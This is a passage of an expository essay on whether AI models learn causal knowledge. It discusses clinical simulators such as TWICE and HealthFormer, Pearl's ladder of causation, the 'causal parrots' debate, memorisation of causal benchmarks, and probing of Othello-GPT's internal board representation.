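More of the simulated patients died when the researchers raised C-reactive protein or creatinine. Adding years to the patients' ages had a weaker effect, and deaths rose clearly only at 15 added years. The most telling result was that simulated patients received the antiviral drug remdesivir less often when the researchers raised their creatinine. High creatinine is a sign of poor kidney function, and guidelines at the time advised caution with remdesivir in such patients. Doctors followed those guidelines, so the model had learned their prescribing habits as well as the course of the disease.

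Akagi and colleagues call these simulations counterfactual, and they label the creatinine experiment "what if kidney function were worse?" Let h stand for the rest of the patient's record, X for creatinine, x′ for its new value and Y for death. The model's whole training consisted of predicting what comes next in real records, so the edited simulation estimates

P(Y | h, X = x′)

which is how often death follows in records that read this way. The question in the label asks for

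P(Y | h, do(X = x′))

which is how often death would follow if something changed this patient's creatinine. The two are equal if h includes everything that affects both creatinine and survival. A hospital record doesn't include all of that. It may lack how frail the patient looks, or a kidney disease that another hospital diagnosed.

The edit could represent different actions. If the laboratory printed a falsely high creatinine reading, doctors would withhold remdesivir, but the patient's kidneys would be healthy and the risk of death would barely change. If a toxin damaged the kidneys, creatinine and the risk of death would both rise. The edited record looks the same in either case. The simulated drop in remdesivir use may well be close to the real causal effect of a printed reading on the doctor who sees it, but the simulated deaths reflect the illnesses that usually accompany a high reading.

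Editing one number also leaves the rest of the record unchanged, which can produce a patient unlike any in the training data. Lyu and colleagues tried a similar edit on TWICE. Moving a patient's last creatinine value from the lowest tenth to the highest lowered the predicted risk of death by 0.6 percentage points, a change indistinguishable from zero. The same edit to lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen, raised the predicted risk by 3.6 points. They conclude that such edits measure how much the model relies on a value and do not measure physiology.

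Akagi and colleagues checked their simulations against patterns known from earlier research, such as more deaths among patients with worse kidney function, and most of the results agreed. This is good evidence that the model learned the associations in its data, but it is no evidence that the model can predict the effects of interventions, because a model that had learned only associations would also have passed. Testing for that requires a case where the association in the records differs from the effect of intervening, as it did for the pneumonia patients with asthma. A simulator that predicted low mortality for them would have matched the known pattern and still led a hospital to the wrong decision.

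Akagi and colleagues did not simulate different treatments, which they say would require robust causal modelling. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, similarly warns that a difference between two simulated futures may come from how doctors select patients for treatment, or from unrecorded actions, rather than from the treatment.

### Adding a drug to the record

Other groups have written treatments into patients' records. Sainsbury and colleagues did this for ten pairs of a drug and a measurement, with 500 intensive-care patients for each pair. In four pairs, the measurement moved in the direction expected from pharmacology. In two more, the result matched the circumstances in which doctors give the drug, and in the remaining four it was wrong. Insulin lowers blood sugar, but adding it to the records raised blood sugar in the simulation, because doctors give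 insulin to people whose blood sugar is high.

Lyu and colleagues designed a more demanding test. They inserted a drug order at a point when doctors would normally act, such as after a high potassium reading, and simulated 50 futures. They compared these with 50 futures in which the program blocked every drug under study. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each drug should do.

TWICE did well on side effects. In its predictions, insulin raised the chance of dangerously low blood sugar by 3.1 percentage points, while the other drugs in that comparison raised it by at most 0.6. The steroid dexamethasone raised the chance of high blood sugar, a known side effect of steroids, by 10.9 points. Pantoprazole, which protects the stomach and should affect none of the outcomes, barely changed them. TWICE was not trained on any pharmacology text, so it must have learned these effects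 from the records.

The model did badly at simulating the intended effects of treatments. Insulin is a correct treatment for high potassium, while potassium chloride is dangerous because it adds potassium. In the simulations, insulin made the next reading 1.8 percentage points more likely to be below 5.5, and potassium chloride made it 1.3 points more likely. For patients on a ventilator with low blood oxygen, turning the oxygen supply down helped about as much as turning it up. Lyu and colleagues compared a correct treatment with an opposite one in four situations, and the opposite treatment did not make the simulated patients worse in any of them.

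Their explanation is that an order reflects what the doctor knows. Suppose 100 patients have a potassium reading of 6.5. In ten of them the reading is false, because blood cells burst in the tube and leaked potassium into the sample. Their doctors notice, and give potassium chloride to the five of these ten whose real level is low. All five have normal readings afterwards, and nobody whose potassium is really high gets the drug. A model that learned these records perfectly would predict that potassium chloride brings a high reading down to normal.

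Doctors seldom choose a drug for its side effects, so the choice is only weakly related to the patient's existing risk of those effects. Ordinary records therefore come closer to a randomised trial for side effects than for intended effects. This would explain why TWICE could learn that steroids raise blood sugar but not that potassium chloride raises potassium.

The architecture does not seem to be at fault, because a standard statistical method for estimating treatment effects did worse when Lyu and colleagues gave it similar patient histories. It estimated that insulin would reduce the chance of a potassium reading below 5.5 by 11 percentage points. Pearl had said that language models given raw data would have the same difficulty as people, and this result supports him. But it also weakens the idea that learning from human summaries is a handicap. A language model can learn from one sentence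 in any pharmacology textbook that potassium chloride raises potassium, which TWICE did not learn from 1.57 billion tokens of patient records.

### Comparisons with randomised trials

Lyu and colleagues also imitated two trials. In the RECOVERY trial, dexamethasone cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators to 0.64 times the rate under usual care, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.51 to 0.81. TWICE estimated the ratio at 0.95, with an interval of 0.88 to 1.04, so a doctor relying on it would have seen little reason to give the drug. The comparison is rough because it used only 32 patients and counted deaths in hospital, while the trial counted deaths within 28 days.

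The other trial, ROSE, found that a muscle-relaxing drug made no difference to deaths from severe lung failure, and TWICE got the same result. This match means little, because no drug the researchers inserted in either imitation, including pantoprazole, changed the predicted risk of death by more than 2.5 points. A model that responds so little to single orders would match almost any trial that found no effect.

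*Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable comparison. Its model, HealthFormer, was trained on data from more than 15,000 people in a research project that took measurements at planned visits, including blood, sleep, body composition and diet. The researchers compared its predictions with 41 results from published trials of drugs, exercise and other treatments by creating artificial patients who matched each trial's participants and adding the treatment to their records. The model predicted the direction of the effect correctly in all 41 cases, and the predicted size fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval in 30.

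| Treatment and measurement | HealthFormer's predicted change | Change in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Ezetimibe, LDL cholesterol | −18.1% | −18.6% |
| Amlodipine, blood pressure | −7.9% | −7.5% |
| Rosuvastatin, LDL cholesterol | −24.7% | −46% |
| High-dose semaglutide, body weight | −8.3% | −14.9% |
| Ramipril, blood pressure | −10.1% | −2.4% |

The perfect score on direction is less impressive than it sounds, because doctors use these treatments to improve blood pressure, cholesterol, blood sugar or weight, so "it gets better" was nearly always the right answer. People also tend to start treatment when a measurement is unusually high, and unusually high measurements tend to fall by themselves. A model that had learned only this pattern would get most of the directions right and exaggerate the benefit of a drug like ramipril. A harder test would include treatments that do nothing or do harm,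 as Lyu and colleagues' test did.

But chance and falling measurements do not easily explain why so many of the sizes were close. HealthFormer may have had an easier task than TWICE. Its participants came to planned visits instead of being measured whenever a doctor was worried, and it predicted blood tests and weight, which respond more directly to a drug than survival does. Lutsker and colleagues say that HealthFormer learns associations and is not a causal engine. They think it underestimated the effects of the strongest drugs because few people in its training data had changed that much.

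Human analysts can get closer to trial results when they design an observational study to imitate a particular trial. The RCT-DUPLICATE project did this for 32 trials. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.82 between the project's estimates and the trials' results. The correlation was 0.93 for close imitations and 0.53 for the others, although the analysts divided them this way only afterwards. To imitate a trial, analysts use medical knowledge to decide which patients to include and which treatments to compare. Training a model to predict the next event doesn't involve these decisions.

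Knowledge of this kind can also help a machine. *ICare-DT* (2026) tested 16 standard programs for estimating treatment effects, using data with artificial drug effects of known size. For a course of treatment that no patient had received, none of the programs did better than predicting that the drug would do nothing. A program that started with the general form of the drug response recovered the effects from the same data.

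## How causal knowledge reaches a language model through text

Language models can learn causal effects by reading about them, including effects that models trained on records failed to find. TWICE largely missed the benefit of dexamethasone that the RECOVERY trial had found. A language model trained on an account of that trial doesn't need to estimate the effect, because the account states it.

The statement "patients assigned to dexamethasone died less often" describes an intervention. In Pearl's notation, it concerns P(death | do(dexamethasone)), a second-level quantity, even though the model receives it as a string of tokens like any other. Less formal writing also often describes an action and what followed, as when someone writes on a repair forum that their engine started after they cleaned the spark plugs.

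Text also contains explanations and methods that records lack. A pharmacology textbook explains that insulin moves potassium out of the blood and into cells, so a reader can predict what insulin will do in patients nobody has studied. Researchers who publish a death rate adjusted for severity have already decided what to adjust for, and they usually give their reasons. Statistics textbooks explain how to make such decisions, and a model could in principle apply the method to figures that no textbook contains.

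Trial reports are higher on Pearl's ladder of causation than hospital records, which are mostly first-level (observational) data, so human summaries are more useful for answering causal questions. A developer who replaced a model's medical articles with the hospital records behind them would probably make it worse at judging which treatments work. Pearl's own theory therefore implies that learning from human summaries is an advantage, although his hospital example sounds like a complaint about it. Only raw data from experiments would be as useful.

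### How a text predictor can learn a causal fact

Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79, presumably because rich countries have more of both. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, use a simplified version to show how a learner confined to the ladder's first level can still pick up causal facts. Suppose half of all countries are rich. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if a coin lands heads, and has many laureates if a second coin lands heads. Poor countries have neither. Then

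P(many laureates) = 1/4

P(many laureates | much chocolate) = 1/2

P(many laureates | do(much chocolate)) = 1/4

A table of countries gives the first two figures but not the third. The same table could come from a world in which chocolate does produce laureates, and there the third figure would be 1/2. Adding the sentence "wealth drives both, and neither affects the other" is enough to determine the third figure. It implies that feeding people chocolate would not produce more laureates, so the third figure must equal the first.

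If the data are the articles about chocolate instead of the countries, then how often writers make that statement is an ordinary frequency, which a program can learn just by observing text. Zečević and colleagues call this a loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem, but the theorem still holds. It limits what someone can learn by observing a system, and articles about the system are observations of the people who studied it.

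Text carries causal information clearly enough that programs much simpler than language models can find it. *Causal Discovery Using Proxy Variables* (2017) computed statistics on how English Wikipedia uses 1,970 pairs of words. For each pair, at least 18 of 20 people had agreed on how the two words were causally related. The best method identified the cause correctly 85% of the time.

### What is missing from the text

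Writers leave out many of the results that researchers collect. Suppose twenty teams test a useless drug, each using the usual 5% threshold for a significant result. On average, one team will find a significant difference by chance. If only that team publishes, the literature will contain one trial, in which the drug appears to have an effect. Anyone who pooled the twenty datasets would see that the drug does nothing, but a model that learns from articles has only the one published trial to learn from.

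Publication also loses detail. A reported drop in deaths from 25% to 17.5% with a drug is an average, so readers can't tell from it whether the drug helped older patients and harmed younger ones. The patient-by-patient data might show that. Text also contains the mistakes that researchers share, as when the medical literature wrongly credited hormone therapy with protecting the heart.

Some knowledge goes unpublished because the people who have it only need it among themselves. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, measured this for the shorthand in doctors' notes. They chose 100 abbreviations from one hospital's discharge notes, asked language models what each one meant in a short sentence, and estimated how many documents in the models' training text use it in that sense. One of the training collections, Dolma, contains 4.5 terabytes of mostly online text.

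| Abbreviation | Meaning | Uses in the hospital's notes | Documents in Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|
| HKS | heel-knee-shin test | 6,457 | 1 |
| AVSS | afebrile, vital signs stable | 10,766 | 12 |
| EOMI | extraocular movements intact | 179,351 | 875 |
| GBM | glioblastoma | 1,824 | 204,479 |

The pattern makes sense because people write about a brain cancer in research papers and patient forums, but rarely write about a patient whose temperature and pulse are normal. Across all the abbreviations, frequency in the notes was almost unrelated to frequency in Dolma (correlation 0.15).

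Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on "AVSS". On a second set of abbreviations, models did better when the relevant meaning appeared more often in their training text, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.72. Larger models needed fewer examples. Of four LLaMA models trained on the same text, the smallest got 54% of the 100 abbreviations right and the largest 71%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training text is not public, got 96%, so the gap can be closed.

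Training on hospital notes seems to help. MeLLaMA, a model trained further on notes from the same database, scored 84%, compared with 61% for the model it was built from. Understanding shorthand takes vocabulary rather than causal knowledge, but a reader who can't follow the notes can't learn anything else from them.

### False claims in the training text

Jia and colleagues also looked at what happens when the text is wrong. They chose 12 disputed or debunked medical claims, such as that vaccines cause autism. For each, they examined up to 100 documents in which the claim's two key terms appear close together, and used GPT-4o to sort them into those that support the claim, those that oppose it, and the rest.

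Of the Dolma documents that took a side on each claim, 66% endorsed magnet therapy for arthritis, 61% linked fluoride to cancer, 31% linked vaccines to autism, and 4% said vaccines contain microchips. Most of the supporting documents came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few came from peer-reviewed research.

Three of the tested models were trained on public collections of this kind, and none of them denied the claims about magnets and fluoride. The share of documents supporting a claim predicted a model's errors better than the number did. The counts in Dolma fit this pattern. An estimated 46,000 documents support the link between vaccines and autism and only 330 support magnet therapy, but a much smaller share of the documents about magnet therapy dispute it. Pearl's description of a language model as an average of people's judgments fits these results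 quite well.

The wording of a question can change how a language model responds to a claim. When Jia and colleagues asked four general-purpose models whether there was any evidence for a claim, the models denied it in 85% of answers and supported it in 10%. When the question assumed the claim was true, as in "How do vaccines contain microchips?", they denied it in 54% and supported it in 31%. The training text was the same in both cases, so the answers cannot have come from a single stored average of that text. A question that assumes the claim resembles the writing of people who believe it, which may be why it led to more answers like theirs. The study tested only a dozen claims on small models, with at most 11 billion parameters.

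### The causal parrots argument

Because text contains causal statements, Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, this is only because its training text contained the answer and repeating it kept the training penalty low. They call such a model a "causal parrot". They suggest that someone who works out from thermometer readings that air gets colder with altitude understands the relation, but someone who reads it on Wikipedia does not.

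This distinction is odd, because the temperature and altitude readings alone fit the theory that cold air raises mountains as well as they fit the theory that altitude cools the air. Anyone who rejects the first theory is relying on knowledge from outside the readings.

The conjecture does describe some behaviour of older models. GPT-3 answered that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. When the prompt contained this answer followed by "is what most people say, but in reality", GPT-3 correctly continued that the two weigh the same. Writers usually introduce corrections with phrases like this one, which contains no information about physics.

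*On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) found that models answer causal questions more accurately when the relation occurs more often in their training text. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models were no better at causal reasoning on material from a public training collection than on material outside it. It cites earlier work which found that a model reliably memorises a text only after more than 100 repetitions. A model may therefore never learn a causal finding that appears in one obscure paper, even if the paper is in its training text.

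In *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, the philosopher Justin Tiehen disputes the older argument that a text predictor can't reach causal answers through first-level learning. He grants that nobody can see a counterfactual in the world, but notes that the words "would have" are as visible in a text as the word "red". Let x be the event that a text describes a firing squad, and y the event that it goes on to discuss what would have happened if one man had not fired. Learning P(y | x) is a first-level task, so Pearl's ladder doesn't rule out a system that learns which causal statements belong in which stories.

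Tiehen sees this as a fault in Pearl's proposed test, not an achievement by the machines. In the test, a machine has to answer causal questions about a simple story. A text predictor could pass while depending entirely on people who can act and imagine, and who wrote down the results. Tiehen quotes Ada Lovelace's remark that a computing machine has "no pretensions to originate anything".

That objection concerns where the knowledge came from, and people also get most of theirs second-hand. Pearl himself told Mackenzie that a language model resembles someone taught by teachers who had learned from books. He thinks people differ from language models because people are born with a causal template that they can update. We can test whether a language model has acquired anything that does the same job by asking it questions whose answers nobody has written down.

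### Recall on familiar tests

Early results overstated how well language models can identify causes. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave language models the names of two variables, but no data, and asked which one causes the other. Repeating the question for every pair of variables produces a causal graph. On standard benchmarks, such methods beat statistical programs that had the data, which led some researchers to suggest that language models might be enough for causal discovery.

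The standard causal benchmarks date largely from the 1990s, and their answers are online. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, checked whether GPT-4 had memorised them. Given only the name of a medical benchmark, Alarm, GPT-4 listed all of its variables, which it could not have worked out through medical reasoning. Given the variable names for three other benchmarks, it also filled in every arrow. On four causal graphs that experts had published after its training cut-off, it scored zero on both tasks.

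Recall alone does not explain the results, however. Srivastava and colleagues also used a method in which the model builds the graph step by step. On a scale where 1 means every arrow is right and none is invented, this method scored 0.93 on an old benchmark and 0.54 on a new graph of similar size about Alzheimer's disease. The drop may partly reflect a harder problem, since the five experts behind the Alzheimer's graph disagreed considerably. The method still scored well above zero on this graph, which the model had never seen.

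The language model's contribution was useful even when incomplete. For a new graph of how COVID-19 affects the lungs, a standard causal discovery program working from simulated data scored 0.07, and the language model alone scored 0.60. The program scored 0.71 when it started from the language model's arrows, which gave it assumptions from text that it could not get from the data.

In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 3,461 questions about causes and effects. They built the questions from BBC and Guardian articles published in early 2024, after the models' training cut-offs. Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four, scored 99% on an old benchmark but 76% on the easier version of the new questions and 69% on the harder one. Chi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly retrieve causal knowledge instead of deducing it.

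The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recall, because the new questions differ from the old ones in more than their date. For example, the harder version includes false causes invented to mislead. Claude 3 Opus also did better on a benchmark that ChatGPT had recently generated (93%) than on one whose source text dates from before 2020 (86%), so newer questions were not always harder for it.

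### Invented words and random names

Replacing the variables with meaningless names is a cleaner way to separate reasoning from recall, since nobody has written that quabs cause blaongs. Zečević and colleagues tried this in 2023. Their questions stated, for example, that one invented thing causes a second, which causes a third, and asked whether the first causes the third. GPT-3 got none of the six questions with invented words right. GPT-4 got all six right and made mistakes only on questions that included real things such as melting poles, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a model that only repeats its training text.

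Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, tested more than 20 models on a kind of reasoning that psychologists call explaining away. If the grass is wet and either rain or a sprinkler could have caused it, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely. People adjust too little for this. On the same tasks, 48 students lowered their estimate of the second cause by only about ten percentage points, while most models lowered theirs by much more. The students also tended to treat two independent causes as if one made the other more likely, and most models did not.

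A system that averaged people's judgments should have shared these errors. The best models may have learned the correct rule from textbooks, but they also applied it to new variables. When Dettki and colleagues replaced the variables' names with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig" and added irrelevant sentences, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning barely changed. These changes affected smaller and older models more. The study covers only one causal structure, with two causes and one effect, and its questions have no single correct numerical answer.

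CLadder, a benchmark from 2023, is much broader. A program generates short stories that include probabilities, along with yes-or-no questions from all three levels of Pearl's ladder. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, using step-by-step reasoning, answered 94.7% of freshly generated questions correctly. It did about as well on a version with nonsense words (94.1%) and on one whose stories contradict common sense (95.2%), although a model relying on remembered facts should have done worse on both.

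Clarke and colleagues nevertheless suspect that the models have learned patterns specific to the CLadder benchmark. Its questions have been public since 2023 and may well be in the models' training text. A simple statistical program that used only surface features, such as the first two numbers and whether the word "increase" appears, reached 87% accuracy after training on other CLadder questions. When the researchers deleted the description of which variable affects which, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted numbers needed for the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, changing "hard-working" to "working" turned GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong.

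These are good reasons to distrust the headline score, but the detailed results don't fit the explanation very well. In one group of questions, the correct answer depends only on whether the question contains the word "not". The simple program got 100% of these right, while GPT-5.6 with reasoning got 70%. A model that had learned the benchmark's patterns should have learned this one first. On counterfactual questions with fixed rules, the same type as the firing squad puzzle, the simple program did no better than guessing (49%) and GPT-5.6 scored 93%. Scoring above chance without the numbers is also less suspicious than it looks, because many of the stories are about everyday subjects and a reader can guess how they turn out.

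The strongest evidence against the models comes from CounterBench, another set of counterfactual questions, which uses abstract names. Every OpenAI model that Clarke and colleagues tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6, scored between 48% and 53%, about the same as guessing. We would expect this if the models' skill were specific to CLadder. But it is strange that models released years apart, with and without step-by-step reasoning, all scored about 50% when the simple program trained on CLadder scored 79%. Clarke and colleagues asked the models for one-word answers, and something about that format may explain the low scores.

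### The same structure in a new setting

Pearl predicted in 2023 that ChatGPT would not apply its solution of the firing squad puzzle to a problem about inoculation. In such a problem, a health ministry might order two clinics to each send a patient a dose, and either dose would be enough to make the patient immune. Would the patient still be immune if the first clinic had sent nothing?

The closest experiment is *Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), in which language models played a game where a door opens only after the player pushes two levers in the right order. Each room has seven levers and three solutions, and the player gets 30 attempts to find all three solutions. In some rooms one lever unlocks any of three others, and in the rest any of three levers unlocks the same final one. The researchers then gave the models the three solutions to one room and tested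 them in another with the same structure but different positions and colours. They compared the models' results with those of people from an earlier study.

| Player | Average attempts without an earlier room | Average attempts after an earlier room |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 15.7 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 |

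Three of the four models beat people at exploring a room from scratch, but people gained more from the earlier room. Among the models, only Gemini's improvement was statistically significant, and GPT-5.2 got no benefit. After the earlier room, people needed 5.0 attempts instead of 9.0 to find their first solution, while no model clearly improved on its first. Gemini improved on the second solution, which took it 1.1 attempts instead of 3.3. Xiang and colleagues conclude that people carry an abstract causal structure into a new room, while models can use one only after they have become familiar with the room.

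Part of the delay may be simply because knowing the structure doesn't reveal which two levers to try first. There are 42 ways to choose two levers in order, and three of them open the door under either structure. The structure becomes useful once the player has one working pair and must decide which lever to keep. Gemini almost always found the second solution on its first try, which suggests that it used the structure as soon as doing so helped much. People may have started faster because they had practised in earlier rooms, whereas the models had only read a list of solutions.

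Pearl's prediction was reasonable for the models he had seen, given how GPT-3 did with invented words, but it has not held up for language models in general. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 answer more than 90% of CLadder's counterfactual questions correctly without coaching on each new story. Even if leaked data inflate that figure, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had already handled names that appear in no text. A weaker version of the prediction has more support. GPT-5.2 could solve a new room from scratch but gained nothing from the solutions to a similar one, which is close to what Pearl meant by having to start again each time.

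## Internal representations of the world in language models

A language model's answers alone rarely show whether it has a world model. A program could predict every position in a game of noughts and crosses by looking up the moves so far in a table, but few people would call the table a model of the game. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use this example to argue that whether a network has a world model depends on what happens inside it. Anyone with a copy of a language model can study what happens inside it by recording and changing its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token in a text.

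### A definition of a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate their definition with a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons, a single number among the activations, turned out to track whether the review was positive or negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world | the reviewers and their feelings |
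| X | the data the network receives | the text of the reviews |
| Z | the activations partway through | the values of all the neurons |
| Y | the output | a prediction of the next character |
| M | a simplified model of the world | whether the reviewer is pleased |

Five functions connect these. The function α turns the world into data, which here means people writing reviews. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the data into activations, and the rest, f₂, turns the activations into output. The function g reads M from the activations, here by looking at one neuron. Finally, φ is the simplification of the world that a person might make, such as labelling each reviewer as pleased or displeased. The activations contain a world model if, for nearly every state w of the world,

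g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

In other words, reading the activations gives the same answer as looking at the world. Both g and φ have to be simple. Otherwise an elaborate g could compute the reviewer's mood by itself, with no contribution from the network.

A network could still meet this definition for uninteresting reasons, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read M directly from the data. It is *emergent* if no such function could read M from the output either. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative must represent sentiment, so finding sentiment inside it would be unsurprising.

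A world model is *causal* if changing it changes some aspect of the output to match. Radford and colleagues made the network write positive or negative reviews by fixing the neuron at different values. The neuron determines the tone but not the next character, so it is a causal model of one aspect of the output. A world model is *local* if it works only for some inputs. For example, a neuron that tracks the mood of reviews might track nothing in a train timetable. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that no one will find more than local models in general-purpose systems.

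The definition requires much less than Pearl does, since a world model must represent the current state of the world but not how actions would change it. A hospital program that tracked how ill each patient was would qualify even if it did not represent the effects of drugs. So a network can have a world model in this sense and still be unable to answer questions on the second level of Pearl's ladder.

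### Reading a board from a list of moves

The best-studied example is a small transformer called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "E3", with one token for each of 60 squares. The training data did not include the rules, the shape of the board or the colours of the discs. After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The network had not simply memorised the games. When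 the researchers trained it without the games that started with one particular move out of the four possible openings, a quarter of the total, its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

Researchers used probes to test whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a simple function, corresponding to g in the definition, that is fitted to predict a property of the world from a network's activations. Here, the probe takes 512 activations and predicts whether a given square is empty, black or white. The researchers fitted it on some games and tested it on others.

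Linear probes, which only multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results, were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the rate of about 27% for an untrained network. Slightly more complex probes were wrong on only 1.7% of squares for the trained network but about 26% for the untrained one, so their low error rate depended on the network's training.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. The earlier linear probes had been trained to predict colour. If an activation is +1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, a black disc gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A linear probe uses the same weights on every turn, so it can't recover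 the disc's colour from that activation. Nanda and colleagues instead trained linear probes to predict "mine", "yours" or "empty", and these reached 99.6% accuracy.

This representation seems to be both learned and emergent. A simple function of the move list can show which squares are occupied, but a disc's colour depends on every later move that flipped it. The model outputs probabilities for the next move, which don't show who owns each disc.

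In one respect, the result counts against the idea that networks only summarise human accounts, because Othello-GPT recovered the board from raw lists of moves, without any text about Othello. But its task was easier than that of TWICE, the model trained on intensive-care records, because the data contained every move and the moves determine the board completely. The program that generated the games also chose at random among the legal moves, so no unrecorded factor influenced both the choice of a move and its result. Doctors' choices, however, depend on many things that hospital records leave out.

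### Changing the board inside the network

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the board, but the network might not use it. To test this, Li, Hopkins and colleagues stopped the network partway through its calculation, adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and let the network finish. Changing a disc's colour changes which moves are legal, so they could check whether the predictions fitted the altered board or the original one.

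Judged against the altered board, the network's top predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves they included and legal moves they left out. The edit worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, where it cut the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The network had never received a game leading to such a board, so these predictions cannot have come from a memorized game.

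Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with simple addition. If x is the list of activations and p is the direction that the probe uses for "mine" on a given square, the edited activations are

x′ = x + c·p

where c is the size of the push. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The equivalent edit for removing a disc from the board reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

These experiments are interventions in Pearl's sense, but on the network rather than on the world. They establish that the network's internal representation of the board causes its predicted moves. Whether a network represents causes in the world is a separate question, although in Othello the two questions are closely related because the legal moves follow from the board.

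The internal board also seems to be fairly independent of the symbols in the data. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on pairs of games. One pair had the same rules but shuffled tokens, so that each square had a different name in each game. The probe directions for the two games had a similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means identical. Rotating one set of directions to fit the other raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions fitted in the same way. In other pairs, where the rules differed, a probe fitted to one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe.

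Pearl doubted that ChatGPT could apply the structure of the firing squad puzzle to a problem about inoculation. Chawla and colleagues' networks use one structure for two sets of names, but only after training on 20 million games of each kind, which is very different from recognising a familiar structure in a single new story.

### Many narrow rules

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) treats training on Othello as evidence that language models can internalise the rules of a system rather than just memorise patterns. Later work on Othello-GPT makes that conclusion look too strong, because much of the model consists of separate rules for particular squares, where a programmer would write one rule for trapping discs and apply it everywhere on the board.

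*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron, found by earlier researchers, that roughly follows this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule covers four squares in one line and ignores whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

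To see how common such neurons are, Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activity from the board with a short series of yes-or-no questions. In one of the later layers, this worked well for 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons that respond to a particular pattern of discs that makes a move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but the network usually still predicted the move without them, so it must have other ways of finding it.

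Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of this. From about the middle of a game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the whole board became correct. A shortcut may be enough by then, since few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But editing the internal board still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network seems to use both the shortcut and the board.

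The structure of a transformer partly explains the patchwork. A person can replay a game by updating the board after each move. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can have 60 moves, so the network has too few layers to update the board move by move and has to work out many parts of it at once.

The results are good but imperfect. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game to 7.1% at move 58. They also found that probes of the network's activations can distinguish legal from illegal moves, and different ways of breaking the rules from each other. They have not yet tested whether changing these activations would make the network play an illegal move.

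Othello-GPT still meets Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, because it concerns the state of the board and doesn't require general rules for how the board changes. But Pearl and Mackenzie's mammoth hunters could judge a hunt unlike any they had seen because their picture of what affects success applied to every hunt. A patchwork of local rules may not work in new situations, although Othello-GPT did handle the impossible boards that researchers gave it.

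### Maps and dates in Llama-2

Othello-GPT never receives any prose, so it isn't a language model in the ordinary sense. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a literal map of the world in Llama-2, a family of Meta language models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They gave the models 39,585 place names, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They used the same method to predict the death years of 37,539 historical figures and the dates of artworks and news headlines.

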